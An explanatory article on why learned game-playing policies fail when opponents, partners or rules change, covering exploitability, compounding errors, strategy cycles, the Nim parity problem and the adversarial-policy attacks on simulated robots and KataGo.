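# Why learned policies fail when conditions change in games and multi-agent systems

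## What is a narrow policy, and which conditions can shift?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical score called a reward. This cycle repeats as the situation changes, and the agent gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Programs trained this way have played backgammon, chess and Go at champion level, but some have odd weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that the Go program KataGo, which was far stronger than any human professional, lost more than 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs could beat.

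What the agent learns is a policy: a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. The notation π(a | s) stands for the probability that policy π picks action a in situation s. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic one mixes. Training aims to raise the return, which is the total reward over a game, usually with later rewards counting for less:

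return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One interpretation is that the game has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Luck affects most games, so the agent maximises the expected return, an average over the starting positions, the agent's own random choices and how its surroundings respond. During training, that average covers only the situations that occur in training, weighted by their frequency. These situations and their frequencies make up the training distribution.

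Games with more than one player are classified by their rewards. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, the rewards add up to zero, so one player's gain is another's loss. In a cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. All other games, including most markets and negotiations, are called general-sum games.

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, which are the easiest training partners to obtain. Albrecht and colleagues call this "policy self-play" to distinguish it from a looser usage of "self-play" in which the players only share a learning algorithm. Policy self-play is fast because every player's experience trains the same policy, but it requires the players to have symmetrical roles.

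Board-game programs usually add tree search, examining possible continuations before each move. KataGo's neural network has a policy output, which suggests likely moves, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning. The search starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. The number of positions examined per move, called visits, measures the search effort. In training, the policy output learns to match the result of the search, and the value output learns to predict who wins the self-play game. The search must also predict the opponent's replies, and in ordinary self-play it uses the program's own policy to do so, which means it plans against an opponent who plays as the program does.

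### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected return against the other players' fixed policies. There may be several, and a best response to one opponent can do very badly against another. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that fixing the opponent's policy turns the game into a single-agent problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a best response.

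A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In two-player zero-sum games, all equilibria give a player the same expected return, called the value of the game, and a player who follows an equilibrium policy can expect at least that value against any opponent.

In cooperative games, by contrast, a policy that is optimal with one partner can fail with another. Albrecht and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose A or B, and both earn 10 if they match and nothing if they do not. The players are in equilibrium if both choose A or both choose B. In a third equilibrium, each player picks by tossing a coin, and each earns 5 on average. If a player from a pair that settled on A is matched with one from a pair that settled on B, both earn nothing, even though each earned the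 maximum with its original partner.

### Which conditions can change

The mathematical description of a game consists of the players, a distribution of starting positions, the dynamics (how actions change the position), the rewards, and a rule for what each player can observe. An agent's expected return depends on all of these and on the other players' policies, so it can drop even when the agent's own policy has not changed. A shift is a difference in any of these conditions between training and use.

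| What shifts | Example from a game |
|---|---|
| Opponent | A poker agent that practised against cautious players meets one who raises on every hand. |
| Partner | In a kitchen game, an agent used to a partner who fetches the plates joins one who waits for them. |
| Starting position | A chess agent that always began from the normal setup starts with its back row shuffled. |
| Dynamics | Rain falls on a racing track, and the same turn of the wheel now produces a wider curve. |
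| Reward | A football agent that learned to score goals enters a league that also deducts points for fouls. |
| Observation | Fog hides half of a strategy-game map that was fully visible in training. |

The reward row differs slightly from the others. If the agent is no longer learning and does not observe its score, it plays exactly as before, and only the standard of success changes.

One could also argue that the first two rows belong under dynamics, because from a single agent's point of view the other players are part of the surroundings, and the same move against a new opponent leads to a different next position. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) have no separate category for other players in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, and they note that the classification depends on whether one models a single agent or all of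 them jointly. The rows are still worth keeping separate because other players have aims, unlike a wet track. An opponent may deliberately look for the agent's weak points, while a partner wants the same outcome as the agent but may have different habits.

The word "robust" means very little unless the writer names the shift. Hu, Hady and colleagues point out in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a policy can tolerate random noise and still fail when a partner's conventions change. They ask researchers to state what changed, when it changed, what adaptation the agent was allowed and what counted as success. The allowed adaptation is easy to overlook, but an agent that must cope at once with a frozen policy faces a harder test than one that may first practise under the new conditions. Hu and colleagues also consider changes in the number and roles of agents,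 which can alter several rows of the table together.

### What makes a policy narrow

A narrow policy is one that has learned few ways to succeed, in few situations. Two chess agents might both beat the same ten training opponents every time, though one always wins with the same opening trap and the other can win with the trap, with a slow attack or in the endgame. Their training records would be identical, and the difference would appear only when an opponent declined the trap.

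A policy can meet one half of the definition without the other. An agent may know a dozen ways to win on a single map, or have one trick that works on a hundred maps. Narrowness is also a matter of degree, and it does no harm if the conditions never change. A program that only ever faces those ten opponents loses nothing by relying on its trap.

Researchers assess narrowness by how random a policy is, how much the policies in a group differ, and how wide a range of situations training covers. No single number measures it, and these three properties are easy to confuse because "diversity" can describe them all.

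Policy entropy measures how evenly one policy spreads its probability over the available actions. In situation s it is

H(π(· | s)) = −Σₐ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A deterministic policy has entropy zero, and a policy that gives n actions equal probability reaches the maximum, ln n. To get one figure for a whole policy, researchers typically average over the situations that the agent visits. Such an average contains no information about situations that the agent never reaches, which are often the ones that matter after a shift.

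Population diversity describes a group. If one rock-paper-scissors player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, each has zero entropy, yet the group covers every move. A hundred copies of a player who chooses uniformly at random each have maximum entropy, but the group has no diversity because its members are identical. The measure of diversity also needs to be stated, because two policies may choose different actions and reach the same result, or differ in a single action that decides the game.

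The variety of training situations is separate from the policy's entropy and the diversity of the group. A racing agent may train alone on a thousand tracks and still learn a deterministic policy, which has zero entropy. Domain randomisation, which Wibowo and colleagues describe as broadening the visual or physical conditions of training, deliberately adds such variety. The three quantities can influence each other. Random actions lead an agent into positions it would otherwise miss, and a mixed group of opponents makes the training games more varied. But a rise in one quantity is not evidence of a rise in another.

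### Exploitability, and an example with three moves

None of these quantities measures how badly a policy can lose. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability does. For player 1 with policy π₁ it is

exploitability(π₁) = v − min U₁(π₁, π₂)

where v is the value of the game to player 1, U₁ is player 1's expected return, and the minimum runs over every policy π₂ that the opponent could use. It is the gap between what perfect play guarantees and what this policy earns against its best response. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) writes the quantity in this form for each player and adds the two together.

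In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a draw scores 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third, and the value of the game is zero. A player might instead choose rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2.

| Opponent always plays | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected return per round |
|---|---|---|---|
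| Scissors | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Rock | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Paper | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

If an opponent mixes moves, the policy's return is a weighted average of the values in the last column, so no opponent can push the return below −0.3. The policy's exploitability is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3.

How well the policy scores depends on which opponents it meets. Against opponents who play scissors 70% of the time, rock 20% and paper 10%, it earns an average of 0.13 a round, so it would look strong if tested only on them. Against opponents who play paper 70% of the time, rock 20% and scissors 10%, it loses an average of 0.17 a round. Its exploitability is 0.3 in both cases, because exploitability is the policy's average loss per round against the worst possible opponent, however rarely that opponent appears. The policy's average score against expected opponents therefore can't be inferred from its worst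 case, or the worst case from the average.

The equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero, but it also earns zero on average against every opponent, even one who plays scissors every time. Against that opponent, the 0.5/0.3/0.2 player averages 0.2 points a round. A player who always chooses rock earns a full point a round but has an exploitability of 1.

The entropy of the 0.5/0.3/0.2 policy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats, about 94% of the maximum of ln 3, or 1.10. The player still loses an average of 0.3 a round to an opponent who always plays paper. Swapping the probabilities of paper and scissors, so that paper has 0.2 and scissors 0.3, leaves the entropy at 1.03 but improves the worst result to −0.2, because exploitability depends on which move has which probability and entropy does not.

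Even a policy with maximum entropy can be exploited. Maximum entropy gives zero exploitability in rock-paper-scissors only because the three moves are symmetrical. Suppose the game had a fourth move, "forfeit", which loses to the other three and draws with itself. A player who picks all four with equal probability has the highest possible entropy, 1.39 nats, but loses 0.25 a round on average to an opponent who always plays paper.

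Published exploitability figures need care in comparison because papers define the term differently. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, defines NashConv as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players. If both players use the 0.5/0.3/0.2 policy, NashConv is 0.6 and exploitability is 0.3. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) does not divide by the number of players, so under its convention the same pair has an exploitability of 0.6.

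A computer can calculate a policy's exact exploitability only for fairly small games. *NashDreamer* (2026) records the policy's action probabilities at every decision point, then searches the full tree of possible games for each player's best response. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for this method. As Wang and colleagues explain, the result achieved by an opponent trained to beat a Go policy is a lower bound on that policy's true exploitability. If the search for such an opponent fails, the policy may be sound, or the search may have been too weak.

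## Why does success in training not guarantee success elsewhere?

A training score weights each situation by how often it occurs in training, so a rare situation has almost no effect on the score, however badly the agent handles it. The same situation may be common where the agent is later used.

### Errors outside the training distribution

Suppose a policy picks a wrong action in a fraction e of the situations in its training distribution. The further a new distribution is from the training distribution, the higher the policy's error rate there could be. A common measure of this difference is total variation distance, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no situations in common.

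"The policy errs" is itself an event. It has probability e in training, and if the distance is d, no event can gain more than d in probability. So

error in use ≤ e + d

With e = 0.001 and d = 0.3, the error rate could rise from 0.1% to as much as 30.1%. A policy comes close to that limit, at 30.07%, if 30% of the situations in use never occurred in training and it gets every one of them wrong.

The bound is a theorem, but it describes the worst case, and the same values of e and d can occur with no errors at all in use. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the bound over-pessimistic because it allows the errors to fall on any set of inputs, and a real learner may be incapable of producing the worst-case pattern.

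Ben-David and colleagues proved the original result in 2010 for programs that sort inputs into two classes. Their version has a further term, which *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes as the difference between the correct labels in the two settings. In a game, the equivalent is that the right action changes in a familiar situation. For example, a familiar corner needs a different steering angle when the racing track is wet. If the agent cannot observe the rain, the distance d can be zero and the policy still fails.

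A high average win rate can hide a serious mistake in a rare position. If a position makes up one in a million of the positions in training and games last 200 moves, it appears in about one game in 5,000. Even if misjudging it turns a certain win into a certain loss, the overall win rate falls by only 0.02 percentage points. A researcher comparing two evenly matched programs would need about six million games just to reduce the sampling error to that size. Training also does little to correct the mistake, because the position supplies only a millionth of the examples. But an opponent who can steer every game to that position wins every game.

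### How one mistake leads to others

In a game, an agent's moves affect what it sees next. One error can therefore lead it into positions that training covered poorly, where it is more likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) discuss this problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's actions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, they point out that the agent's influence on what it sees violates the standard assumption in statistical learning that examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

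Suppose that, in situations the expert would visit, an agent departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each of a task's H steps. If it recovered immediately from every slip, it would make εH mistakes on average. Ross and Bagnell had already shown that the loss can instead grow in proportion to εH², up to a ceiling of H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal explanation. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and an agent that never recovers loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps.

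For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, adding up these possibilities gives an expected loss of about 4.9 steps, compared with 0.1 for an agent that always recovers. At H = 200 the expected loss is about 18.8 steps, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples it. The same paper proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this H² growth in every task.

Imitation learning errors can be worse when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. In its worst-case example, the error grows by a factor of 17/16 per step, up to a ceiling, which compounds to a factor of roughly 380 over 100 steps.

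Many real tasks are more forgiving, since a driver who drifts a little can usually steer back. Ross and colleagues also propose a remedy, to keep training the agent on the situations its own policy leads to. Self-play incidentally does something similar, because the agent practises in positions that its own mistakes produced. But its opponent in those games was a copy of itself, and a new opponent can push it into unfamiliar positions and keep it there. Compounding error is therefore a plausible danger for agents trained by self-play, as well as a proven one for imitators.

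### Exact and approximate equilibrium

An exact equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum expected return against any opponent, and the proof does not depend on how any player behaved during training. The guarantee may not hold if the rules, rewards or observations change, because the policy is an equilibrium policy for the original game and may not be one for the new game.

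Programs for large games only approximate an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to one, but Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) add in *SUB-PLAY* that real self-play cannot guarantee this in finite training. A trained policy has been shown to work only against the deviations that its training partners tried.

A made-up board game shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that either player can force an unusual opening, which leads to a draw with correct play. The agent has hardly practised this opening and plays it badly. When two copies of the agent reach it, both blunder and each wins about half the time, so neither learns that the opening is worth choosing. An opponent who has studied only this opening wins every game with it. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the agent averages zero in self-play, which equals the value of the game, but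 its exploitability is 1.

In any symmetric zero-sum game, the average score in self-play is zero however well the agent plays, so researchers have to measure progress against other opponents, often earlier versions of the same agent. Wang and colleagues argue that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and train the agent to resist them. If so, the remaining weaknesses are the ones that self-play has trouble finding, and more of the same training may not find them.

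In cooperative and general-sum games, even an exact equilibrium does not guarantee that a policy will do well when other players change theirs. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but there is no limit on how much a player can lose when someone else deviates. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who deviates from equilibrium cannot gain, so the other player cannot lose, because one player's loss is always the other's gain. When rewards do not sum to zero, a deviation can hurt both players.

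Suppose two drivers meet at a single-lane bridge. If one crosses while the other waits, the driver who crosses earns 3 and the one who waits earns 1. If both wait, they earn nothing, and if both go, each loses 10. There is an equilibrium in which the northern driver goes first and another in which the southern driver does. If a northern driver and a southern driver who are both used to going first meet, they crash, although each is following an exact equilibrium policy. A driver who goes first with probability 1/14 and otherwise waits is guaranteed an average of at least 0.21 whatever the other does, but under a shared custom that driver would earn either 1 or 3.

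A zero-sum game with three or more players has a similar problem, because one player's deviation can hurt a second player and benefit a third.

Self-play also tests fewer deviations in cooperative games than in zero-sum games. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, explain that a zero-sum agent keeps earning rewards for exploiting its opponent, so training keeps producing new situations. Once two cooperating copies find an equilibrium, they have no incentive to deviate from it, even if it rests on an arbitrary convention.

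### Opponents who form cycles

In self-play, each new version of the agent learns to beat the previous one. This makes the agent stronger in general only if beating the latest version also means beating the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock could learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, so that each version beats the one before it but the agent ends up where it began.

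Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that any such game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two agents' ratings. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others.

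Three imaginary agents show how the split works. A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 60%. An agent's advantage over an opponent is its win rate against that opponent minus 50%. Its rating is its average advantage over all three agents, counting zero for a match against itself, so A's rating is (0.4 − 0.1)/3 = 0.1, B's is 0, and C's is −0.1.

| Match | Advantage of the first agent | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
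|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| B against C | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| C against A | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

From the ratings alone, A should beat C easily, but A loses to C more often than it wins. Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess and Go, can mislead in the same way because they also reduce each player to one number.

Balduzzi and colleagues warn that researchers may not notice a cycle until they have seen all of it. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock is useless, because they would not know that it beats scissors. In two games about dividing limited resources between several contests, Balduzzi and colleagues found that self-play did far worse than methods that train against a population. Those games are highly non-transitive, so the result does not show how much cycles matter in chess or Go.

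In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that non-transitive cycles matter less as players improve. The height of the spinning top represents skill, and its width at each height represents the amount of non-transitivity among players at that level. It is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to nearly everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again near the peak, where play approaches equilibrium. On this view, cycles should pose little risk to a program near the peak.

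Czarnecki and colleagues' proof concerns the wide middle of the spinning top. They imagined strategies in which each player uses its first moves to encode a number identifying its strategy. Both players then look up who should win in a fixed table and play to bring about that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. With half a Go board each, the players can transmit about 1,000 bits, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No human would play this way, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not establish the spinning-top shape.

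The evidence that non-transitivity declines among the strongest agents came from experiments. The researchers sampled about 1,000 agents per game for small games such as tic-tac-toe and Go on a 3×3 board, mostly by varying the depth and random seed of search programs. They found an equilibrium among the agents, set aside the agents it used as a group, and repeated the process with the rest. The size of each group measured the non-transitivity at that skill level, and the groups were largest in the middle. On the 3×3 Go board, however, even the strongest agents needed some variety of styles.

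Records of human games fit the same pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the most non-transitivity at Elo ratings of about 1300 to 1700 in every year studied. *JiangJun* (2023) reports that non-transitivity also peaked at middle ratings in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess).

The search programs sampled for the small games were not trained against one particular strong player. Czarnecki and colleagues also saw the spinning-top shape among agents from AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program whose training did include "exploiters" to deal with non-transitivity. But Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that beats KataGo, amateurs can beat that attacker, and KataGo beats amateurs. This cycle, which runs from superhuman play to weak amateur play, is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong programs are nearly free of non-transitivity.

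It does not refute every form of the claim. Czarnecki and colleagues also use a looser ordering, in which a higher group of strategies need only do at least as well as a lower group overall, so individual upsets are still possible. KataGo may also be much further from equilibrium than its record against humans suggests. The spinning top remains a reasonable description of players who are trying to play well, but its narrow peak is a conjecture and does not guarantee that a strong program is safe from a weak specialist.

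### A rule that the learner never acquires

More examples can often fix poor coverage, but some games depend on a rule that a neural network has trouble learning even when the board is small. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) studied Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several rows, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the work, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), and Ars Technica covered it in *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026).

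Perfect play in Nim requires only simple arithmetic. The player writes the size of each row in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can make every count even with one move. With rows of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the binary numbers are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The columns, from left to right, contain one, two, two and five ones. Removing the whole row of nine changes the counts to zero, two, two and four, which is a winning move.

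Parity is whether a count is odd or even, and changing a single digit reverses it. A player who sees most of a Go board can make a fair guess about who is ahead, but hiding even a small part of a Nim position can leave no clue. In Nim, a network therefore has no approximate patterns to improve on gradually.

Zhou and Riis built a program modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for chess, shogi and Go, and it performed far worse as they added rows. The accuracy in the table is how often the value network correctly classified a position as winning or losing. Guessing would give 50%.

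| Rows | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | close to 50% |

With seven rows, the policy network chose correct moves barely more often than a random policy. The opening position has three winning moves, but more than four million search simulations found none of them because the network gave the search almost no guidance. The usual signs of training progress looked better, as the program fitted its training targets more closely over time and improved against its earlier versions, although with seven rows that improvement largely stopped after about 420 rounds.

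Even the five-row program had serious gaps. It gave the correct opening move a probability of 97.9%, but in a later position with rows of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to a losing move and did not find the winning move in four million simulations. Zhou and Riis call a player who wins from the normal starting position a "champion" and one who finds the best move in every legal position an "expert". A champion may win by steering games towards positions it knows, and lose that advantage if the starting position changes or an opponent moves the game into unfamiliar positions.

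Two control experiments helped locate the problem. Zhou and Riis first replaced the network with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for every position. The tables chose correct moves about twice as often as the network, but judged who was winning about as well as the network did. In the second experiment, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain rows. The best plan in that game is to remove one counter at a time, so parity no longer matters. The original network learned the game within ten rounds of training.

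Both controls used five rows, so they don't directly explain the collapse at seven. Zhou and Riis also say they have not proved that the method cannot master Nim. They tested one main kind of network, which reads the rows in order though their order doesn't matter in the game, and they did not try several newer versions of the search. They measured the decline, and a network's difficulty with parity is a well-supported explanation for it.

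Parity can also matter in ordinary games. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like a small Nim game. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, initially gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%, but its search corrected the mistake after examining a few positions. In a real game, however, it missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. Search can compensate for gaps in what the network has learned, but it may fail if the network assigns the right move too low a probability.

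A learner can also earn full reward in training by learning a rule that serves the wrong goal. This differs from the failure of the Nim program, which had the right goal but did not learn how to reach it.

### Weights that stay fixed after training

Developers usually stop training a policy before they release it, so its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same however often it loses. Ma and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that sells teams of robots or drones. Letting them experiment in the field could cause crashes, so the manufacturer keeps the weights fixed between updates, which may be months or years apart. An attacker who finds one weakness can use it against every customer until the next update.

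Fixed weights make the other weaknesses last longer. The position that appeared in one training game in 5,000 may appear in every game once opponents know to aim for it. A program that was still learning could then train on thousands of examples of its mistake, but a frozen one cannot learn from them. Searching more positions before each move does not change the network that evaluates them.

A policy can still vary its behaviour after developers freeze its weights. If its network has a memory, it can respond to what an opponent did earlier in the game, but only in ways shaped by training. How much the fixed weights reduce its performance therefore depends on whether it learned to adjust to unfamiliar opponents during training.

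## What happens when an opponent plays in an unfamiliar way?

Researchers test how a trained agent handles unfamiliar play by freezing it and training an attacker to beat it through legal moves. The attacker, called an adversarial policy, doesn't have to play well against anyone else. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained such attackers against simulated robots, and one won a blocking game 86% of the time without ever standing up.

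Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents altered what the agent observed, for instance by changing pixels in an image. Few real opponents can do that. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to its camera image. Gleave and colleagues therefore limited their attackers to moving their own bodies, as any player could.

### Simulated robots that win by lying down

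The victims came from an existing collection of agents that compete in a physics simulator. Their developers had trained them by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The others are a penalty shootout and two kinds of sumo, one with human-like bodies and one with four-legged ones. A sumo player wins if it is still standing after its opponent falls.

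Each attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, without access to the victim's weights. It received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw. Training lasted 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In the blocking game, the attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues suspected that the runner's observations of the attacker's body were disrupting its policy. To test this, they "masked" the runner by replacing those observations with a constant value representing a typical starting position.

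| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but almost always won against the attacker. The attacker hardly got in the way, and its advantage came from what the runner observed. An ideal decision-maker never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever is useless, but the runner's network had not learned to do that.

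Unfamiliar behaviour alone was usually not enough to make the victims fail in Gleave and colleagues' experiments. They tested one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games in blocking and sumo, though they won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts. They also found that the random opponent produced almost as unusual activity in the victims' networks as the attacker did, even though it was mostly harmless. The attackers succeeded because training had selected the particular kind of unfamiliar behaviour that made the victims fail.

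The attacks' success varied by game and by victim. In human-like sumo, a player who falls loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. In four-legged sumo, they did much worse still. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when it observes more numbers that the attacker controls. The human-like opponent's joints supplied 24 of these numbers, compared with 15 for the four-legged one. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

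Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate in the blocking game to around 10%, but the runner then forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Mixing normal opponents into the training reduced this problem, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half originally. New attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first attacker had, but they had to use a different method, lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them. The retraining had apparently fixed the original confusion but left the runner open to a more physical attack.

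These robots performed below human level, so their weaknesses might simply reflect a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo partly because a lack of skill could not explain its weaknesses.

### How to train an attacker against KataGo

Wang and colleagues could submit any position to KataGo's network and read its outputs, but they could not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. In their method, victim-play, the attacker plays repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because learning from the victim's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

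The attacker also uses a modified tree search, since its own policy would predict KataGo's replies poorly. The search uses the attacker's network on the attacker's turns and samples a move from KataGo's policy output on KataGo's turns.

This prediction is still imperfect because KataGo's search may lead it to a different move from the one its policy output favors. A more exact version of the attack runs KataGo's full search at every such point. This multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so an attack on a victim with 4,096 visits would need about 4,096 times as much. Most of the experiments used the policy output alone.

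A new attacker starts with random weights and loses almost every game, which gives it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues reused KataGo's training method, which also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point of the board, so the attacker can learn even from games it loses. They also started the attacker against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved it on to a later version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the newest network, they gradually increased the amount of search that network used.

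A better Go program could beat KataGo, but Wang and colleagues did not want to count that as an attack. They therefore tracked how much computing the attacking program used and checked that it lost to players KataGo would beat easily.

### The pass attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends after two passes in a row. Human players then normally agree on which stones are "dead", meaning they could not have escaped capture, and remove them before counting. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go, this step is skipped and every stone still on the board counts as alive.

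The first attacker exploited this difference. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the game ended when the attacker passed too. KataGo received no points for the area because the attacker's stones were still in it.

This attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker used the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, which is 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

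The result is less impressive than it looks from the number alone. KataGo would have won these games under the scoring rules people usually use. Without search, it also plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, which is not superhuman. But KataGo had trained and played these games under the Tromp-Taylor rules, so a competent player in its position would have captured the stones before passing.

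The attack was harder when KataGo searched even a little. When KataGo used eight visits, the attacker won only 15% of games with the version of its search that needed less compute, though it still won 88% with the exact version. Wang and colleagues then added a simple patch that prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, whose general strength was about the same as before.

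### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure against the patched KataGo, and the new attacker exposed a more serious weakness, which involves how groups of stones are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it.

The attacker first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside, so that they form a ring with enemy stones both inside and outside. It slowly fills the empty points next to the ring. KataGo typically has several chances to save the ring but takes none of them. The attacker then captures the ring, which is so large that KataGo can no longer win.

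| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000, unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000, unpatched | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The results in the last two rows are less certain because each is based on 50 games. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure is roughly 58% to 83%, though even 58% would be remarkable for a player who loses to amateurs.

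More search helps KataGo, but it still loses most games even with ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker did best with only 128 to 600 visits, so its strategy apparently depends little on looking far ahead.

A casual search would probably not have found this weakness. Training the attack took 2,223 V100 days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo and more than 100 times as much as the pass attack needed. The researchers also wrote several simple attacks by hand, but none did well against the patched program.

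KataGo's own evaluation gave almost no warning that it was losing, so anyone relying on its confidence to decide when to distrust it would have found out too late. For most of a typical losing game, its value network predicted a win with more than 99% confidence, and the prediction often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring. In some games, the prediction swung back and forth before settling on a loss. The attacker's predictions changed more slowly and were less confident.

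This also helps explain why extensive search achieved little. Searching further ahead helps only once some of the continuations it examines get close enough to the capture for the network to recognise it.

To look for the source of the error, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or left it open. Activity in the network's successive layers was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few components differed sharply in layer 26. Training on cyclic positions later changed the activity of the same components. These results show roughly where the network processes rings, but not why self-play failed to correct the error.

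### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues tested the attacker, without further training, against two other strong Go programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which suggests that it had not merely memorised a quirk of one network.

Those rates are low, partly because the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it kept getting its opponents' replies wrong. But ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, so a player as weak as the attacker should have almost no chance against it.

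A person was much better at transferring the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without help from a computer. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone unconnected with the research. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits.

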